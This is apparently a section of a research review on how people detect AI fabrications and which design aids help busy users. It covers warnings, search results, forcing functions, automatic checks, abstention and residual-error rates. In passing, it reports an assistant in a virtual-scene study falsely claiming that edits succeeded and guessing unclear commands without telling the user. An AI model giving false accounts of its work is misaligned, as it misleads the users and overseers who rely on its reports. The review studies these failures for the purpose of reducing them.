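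The five patterns are not yet ready for use as a detector. The researchers found 154 groups of similar behaviour and kept 54, partly because the results for these groups also held in data set aside for testing, so those data can't independently confirm the patterns. The pattern of pausing before a follow-up question came from only nine people. Participants had 15 minutes per task, so heavy copying may have been a response to the time limit. The researchers say they have too little data for a predictive model.

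They also didn't test whether behaviour predicts missed errors better than users' own reports do. In principle, logs cover even people who noticed nothing. But they don't show which answers are wrong, since someone who pastes a correct paragraph behaves the same way as someone who pastes a fabrication. Logs could be more useful for interpreting a change in reports. If reports fall while users paste more text unedited and open fewer sources, the company should suspect that users are checking less before it concludes that the assistant has improved.

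### What only the user can report

A low reporting rate matters much less when the aim is to discover new kinds of error, because one clear report can be enough. If a new fault occurs 500 times in a month and users independently report 1% of cases, the chance of at least one report is over 99%. But having more users won't produce reports of faults that none of them can notice, such as a missing warning in a medical reply.

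Users also know things that software cannot look up. Software can compare an AI scribe's note with the transcript of a consultation, but if the doctor examined a patient's knee without saying anything, only the people in the room know about the examination. The person who asked for a "warm cozy" living room is the best judge of whether a grey sofa fits. The log may show that an agent booked a hotel for the dates in the request, but the traveller knows that they meant the following weekend.

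Users' reports can be useful even when they misidentify the fault. Some users who reported missing objects in Chen and Kristensson's city scene, for example, may have been reacting to the assistant's false claims that a building was already in place. If a company had dismissed these reports as false alarms, it could have missed a real fault. A form that lets users describe what happened in their own words, and attaches the conversation, would make such a fault easier to find. A user could write that a shop never appeared, and an engineer could then check the log and see that the shop is outside the district.

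## What helps people notice fabrications, and does it work when they are busy?

People judge fabrications more accurately when evidence appears beside the answer. General warnings have weaker and less consistent effects, and making people stop and think has helped in some experiments but not in others. None of the experiments in this section gave some participants a heavier workload than others, so they can't show directly whether an aid helps busy people. But they give some idea of how much attention each aid requires, and therefore of whether a busy person would use it.

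### General warnings

A warning that an assistant can make mistakes is supposed to make users suspicious enough to check its output. The company only has to add one line of text, which takes the user a second or two to read.

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, tested the effect of warning people that an AI answer might be inaccurate. Each of the 419 participants read 18 answers by GPT-3.5 to general questions, such as what colour the sun is when viewed from space. Six answers were genuine, six contained a minor fabrication (the sun is pale violet) and six contained a major one (the sun is neon green, and space agencies keep this secret). About half of the participants saw the warning with every answer.

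On a scale from 1 to 5, people who saw the warning rated the accuracy of minor fabrications at 3.13, compared with 3.29 for people who didn't see it. For major fabrications, the ratings were 2.30 and 2.56. Both groups rated genuine answers at about 4, so the warning made people slightly better at telling true from false, not just more distrustful. Even with the warning, people on average rated minor fabrications above the midpoint of the scale. They clicked "dislike" more often than people who didn't see the warning, but were about as willing to share the answers.

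The test conditions favoured the warning, because two-thirds of the answers contained fabrications and participants had to rate each answer's accuracy. Someone with a report to finish sees the same warning next to hundreds of mostly correct answers and may soon stop reading it.

Other experiments reviewed by Blanchard and colleagues were less encouraging. In one, warning medical students that ChatGPT can make mistakes made little difference to how often they followed its diagnostic advice. In another, an intervention focused on sources made people more skeptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific false information. These results fit the prescribing experiment, where wrong alerts misled most students despite a similar warning.

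More specific warnings seem more promising. Blanchard and colleagues describe a study in which people got better at verifying errors, and relied on an AI system more appropriately, after reading descriptions of where it tended to fail. The benefit appeared in three domains. Such warnings should suit busy people because they leave less to check. If users know that an assistant often invents opening hours, they can look up one line of a travel plan instead of all 20. However, the evidence is limited because each study in the review kept to one kind of content, such as medical advice, and so can't show whether people check risky content more carefully than other content.

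### Making an answer cheaper to check

A designer can make checking easier instead of telling people to check. An assistant might link each claim to a source, highlight its least certain words, or show search results beside the answer.

Blanchard and colleagues found that people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or noticeable inconsistencies. Highlighting uncertain words and stating that the system had no data on a question also changed people's behaviour, but companies may find these harder to put into practice. Explanations, however, can make people rely more on wrong answers as well as right ones. In one study, people who read explanations thought the answers were better and asked fewer follow-up questions. Sources likely help more because they let readers check a claim, while an explanation may only make the answer feel complete.

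#### Search results beside the answer

*Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of providing search results. Each of 560 participants rated nine AI answers, three of them genuine, three with minor fabrications and three with major ones. One group saw only the answers. A second group also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third group had to run a search themselves, starting from a query the researchers had already typed in, and upload a screenshot of the results.

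| Average accuracy rating (1–5) | No search results | Results already shown | Participants searched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answer | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor fabrication | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major fabrication | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Both kinds of search made people rate fabrications as significantly less accurate, and neither worked significantly better than the other. Results already on the screen are therefore the better choice for a busy person, because they require only reading. But searching for themselves made people trust genuine answers more and feel more confident in their ratings.

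The search results would probably be less helpful in much everyday work. About 91% of them included a correct answer, partly because the questions came from a benchmark of common misconceptions that many websites discuss. A web search won't show whether a company's complaints fell by 18%. Participants also had nothing to do but judge the answers, so they had little reason to ignore the results.

Nahar and colleagues also measured need for cognition, or how much a person enjoys thinking hard. Participants rated how well statements such as "I would prefer complex to simple problems" described them. Those with higher scores gave major fabrications lower accuracy ratings, but they were no better at judging minor ones, even though they were more confident in their ratings overall. Enjoying hard thinking may therefore help people notice obvious fabrications, but it doesn't seem to be enough for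 subtle ones.

Companies may hesitate to provide search results because they make the product look worse. Participants who had them rated the AI model at about 3.3 out of 5 overall, compared with 3.55 for those without. The researchers suggest the ratings were lower because people noticed more of the model's errors, but the extra reading may also have annoyed them.

#### Several answers at once

Another idea is to show users several answers to the same question so that they can see where the model contradicts itself. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people either one GPT-4 answer or ten, with or without colours marking their similarities. They found no statistically significant differences in workload or trust, but the sample was very small.

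Some participants took agreement between the answers as a sign that they were correct, but one of the study's own examples shows that the majority can be wrong. The puzzle was to work out which of three girls has an elder brother. The correct answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten answers began by naming Keira, who is the oldest child in her family. Reading ten answers would also have taken longer than reading one.

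### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function is a step that users must complete before they can continue, designed to make them think for themselves. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2021 study in which Buçinca and colleagues tested three versions. People had to decide before seeing the AI's recommendation, wait for it, or choose whether and when to see it. These steps reduced reliance on wrong recommendations more than explanations did, but people gave the lowest ratings to the versions that worked best.

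#### Writing an answer first

Ashktorab and colleagues tested whether the benefit carries over to writing. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about its policies, using a reference document and an answer suggested by AI. Each person completed eight tasks, half of which came with a fabricated suggestion. The researchers gave each person one of three aids for half of the tasks. Some had to write their own answer before seeing the AI's, some had to read the document first, and some saw highlights on the passages most similar to the AI's answer.

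The aids did not significantly reduce the harm from fabrications. On a six-point quality scale, people's final answers averaged 4.34 when the suggestion was fabricated and 5.77 when it was accurate. The aids may have improved quality overall, but the evidence was borderline (p = 0.079). With only about 11 people per aid, the experiment could easily have missed a useful effect. The aids also had limited room to help, because people used the fabricated suggestions in only about 13% of cases.

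Writing their own answer first did not always stop people from using the AI's fabrications. One participant correctly wrote that they didn't have the information, then adopted the AI's fabricated answer after seeing it. Others combined their own answer with the AI's. Asked about using a company credit card for a personal hotel stay, one participant began with the AI's claim that this was allowed, then wrote that employees should use their own card, so a reader would have to work out which half was true.

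#### Questioning the plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tried forcing functions at an earlier stage, when an AI has made a plan for a piece of writing. They had 214 people review the plan and draft for each of five tasks. In three tasks, the researchers had planted a fault in the plan, such as a missing step, which carried over into the draft. One group had no aid. A second had to pick at least one step and say what the AI had assumed in it. A third had to choose the most important step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A fourth did both.

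People who looked for assumptions accepted faulty work significantly less often than people who did the "what if" exercise. But neither group differed significantly from people with no aid. The paper concludes that looking for assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", but the raw results show only that it worked better than the "what if" exercise, which may not have helped at all.

A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, seems to contradict the first. In it, looking for assumptions cut the odds of an accurate judgement to 0.45 times those of the group with no aid. However, this analysis reverses several of the raw results. The four groups appear in the opposite order, and the faulty tasks, which people had judged less accurately, seem easier. Swapping accurate and inaccurate judgements in the analysis would explain these reversals and would mean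 that looking for assumptions helped, but this is only a guess that the published results neither confirm nor rule out.

The groups did not differ significantly in average workload on the NASA-TLX. People rated the two exercises together as more helpful than looking for assumptions alone, though combining them took more mental effort and did not lead to significantly better judgements. A company that chose an aid by asking users which they found most helpful could therefore pick one that takes more effort without helping them catch more errors.

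#### Why busy people may not benefit

Forcing functions work by adding effort, which busy people are trying to avoid. In Ashktorab and colleagues' study, a participant who first had to write an answer complained that editing someone else's work is easier than starting from scratch.

The time can add up even when each step is short. Suppose someone uses 40 AI answers a day, and two of them (5%) are wrong. A forced question takes 30 seconds per answer, or 20 minutes a day. If it raises the share of errors the person catches from 40% to 50%, they will catch one extra error every five days after spending 100 minutes on the questions. This may be worthwhile if the error is a wrong dose, but not if it is a clumsy sentence in an email.

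Ashktorab and colleagues suggest using forcing functions only when the AI is not highly confident. If the least confident fifth of the answers contained 80% of the errors, asking the question only for those would take four minutes a day, or 25 minutes for each extra error caught. This depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, because a fabrication given with high confidence would get no extra check.

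Busy users can also complete the step without thinking. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiment, people could continue after answering one question about an assumption, and there was no wrong answer. Most participants did more than this minimum on average, but they had set aside an hour for the study and could earn a bonus for good feedback. Someone with a deadline might click the first option.

A forced step may even make people less careful afterwards. In a study by Ashktorab and colleagues, one group had to write their own answer in some tasks. In the other tasks, they used the AI's suggestion 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. The researchers suspect that people were making up for their earlier effort, although the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

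### Checks that the system can make

Software can do some of the checking without using the user's attention. Chen and Kristensson recommend that it verify what has changed in a scene instead of relying on the assistant's account, though they did not test this. For example, when a user asks the assistant to remove a chair, the software could make the edit and then look for the chair in its record of the scene. If the chair is still there, the software would show an error instead of a success message. An airline could similarly check its database for a refund before its chatbot confirms one.

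This kind of check needs a reliable record and a claim precise enough to compare with it. A log can show that an agent opened a file, for example, but not that it understood the contents. Even in the virtual scenes, where the software had the position of every object, only 37 of the 437 faulty exchanges involved a false claim of success or completion. Other rules could detect a building on a road, but no rule can catch an error that only the user would recognise, such as a hotel booking for the wrong weekend.

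Automatic checks can also make users less careful, as the wrong alerts did in the prescribing experiment. Users of an assistant might assume an answer is correct because no check has flagged it, even if no check covers that kind of error.

#### Showing an edit before making it

An assistant can show the user what it is about to change and wait for approval. If someone asks it to clear the chairs from a corner and the preview reads "Delete 14 chairs", they can see at once that the assistant has misunderstood. This is most useful for actions that are hard to undo, such as sending a payment.

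But a preview helps only if people read it. In interviews by Ghosh and colleagues, four of 12 people started with the AI's plan, while five went straight to the draft. Most of these plans had six steps, so a one-line preview might get more attention. It probably wouldn't if it appeared before every small edit. A designer could reserve previews for large or irreversible changes, so a busy user has fewer to read.

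#### Declining to answer

An assistant can also abstain, giving no answer when it lacks the information for a good one. Suppose it would get five of 100 answers wrong, and it abstains on ten questions that include three of those five. It then gives 90 answers, of which two are wrong, so its error rate falls from 5% to about 2.2%. But the user has to answer ten questions without its help, including seven that it would have answered correctly.

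It is hard to get an assistant to abstain at the right time. Chen and Kristensson's assistant could ask for clarification when a command was unclear, but in 33 exchanges it guessed without telling the user. In some cases, ordinary software could enforce abstention instead of relying on the model. For example, it could block a building's placement until the model has received the positions of the surrounding buildings.

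Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues (2026), in *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, studied how people react to an assistant that sometimes withholds advice. They had 455 people make eight financial decisions with advice from an AI. The AI advised some participants on every decision and the others on all but two, which the researchers chose at random. The researchers then measured how often participants switched to the AI's recommendation in the last two decisions, where everyone received advice.

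Among the roughly one in four people who rated their own financial skills most highly, abstention raised acceptance from 38.2% to 53.3% and lowered reported mental burden from 2.64 to 2.14 on a five-point scale. For everyone else, the burden stayed the same and acceptance fell slightly, from 73.4% to 68.1%. So abstention may make an assistant less tiring for people who trust their own judgement, but not for people who depend on its help. The researchers estimate that the lower burden accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance.

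The experiment doesn't show whether abstention helps people notice errors, because all of the advice was correct. If confident users accept more advice of every kind, abstention could reduce the number of fabrications but make users more likely to accept those that remain.

### How many errors remain?

Some aids help users catch more errors, while others stop errors from reaching them. To compare the two, we can calculate the residual rate, which is the share of all outputs that contain an error the user doesn't catch. If p is the share of outputs with an error and H is the share of those errors that the user catches, the residual rate is

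p × (1 − H)

The table uses invented numbers to show how each approach could work out.

| Situation | Outputs with an error (p) | Errors caught (H) | Errors left in 1,000 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 5% | 40% | 30 |
| An aid that helps users check | 5% | 60% | 20 |
| A more reliable assistant, with less careful users | 1% | 20% | 8 |
| A more reliable assistant, with no checking at all | 1% | 0% | 10 |

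In this example, the more reliable assistant leaves fewer errors even if its users stop checking. Users of the original assistant would have to catch 84% of its errors to reduce them to eight. This favours preventing errors, especially for busy people, because prevention doesn't depend on their attention. But it assumes that a company can cut errors by four-fifths, which may be realistic for false claims about refunds and much harder for misunderstood requests.

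H can fall even if users are just as careful as before. Suppose 1,000 outputs contain 50 errors, and users catch half of the 40 easy ones and none of the ten hard ones. H is then 20 out of 50, or 40%. If an automatic check removes all the easy errors, H drops to zero, even though the number of uncaught errors falls from 30 to ten. Anyone looking only at H would think that users had stopped paying attention. Errors may also be harder to notice once they are rare, which would also lower H.

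The residual rate gives every uncaught error the same weight, however serious it is. Repairing 30 uncaught errors at two minutes each takes an hour, while repairing eight at half an hour each takes four hours. An assistant with fewer uncaught errors could do more damage if its errors are worse, such as an invented dose rather than a misspelled name.

The formula also leaves out false alarms. Suppose an aid makes users doubt 10% of correct outputs. If 5% of outputs are wrong, users would doubt 95 of the 950 correct outputs in every 1,000. At three minutes per check, they would spend almost five hours on checks that find no errors. The formula would also give a residual rate of zero to a useless assistant that abstained on every question.
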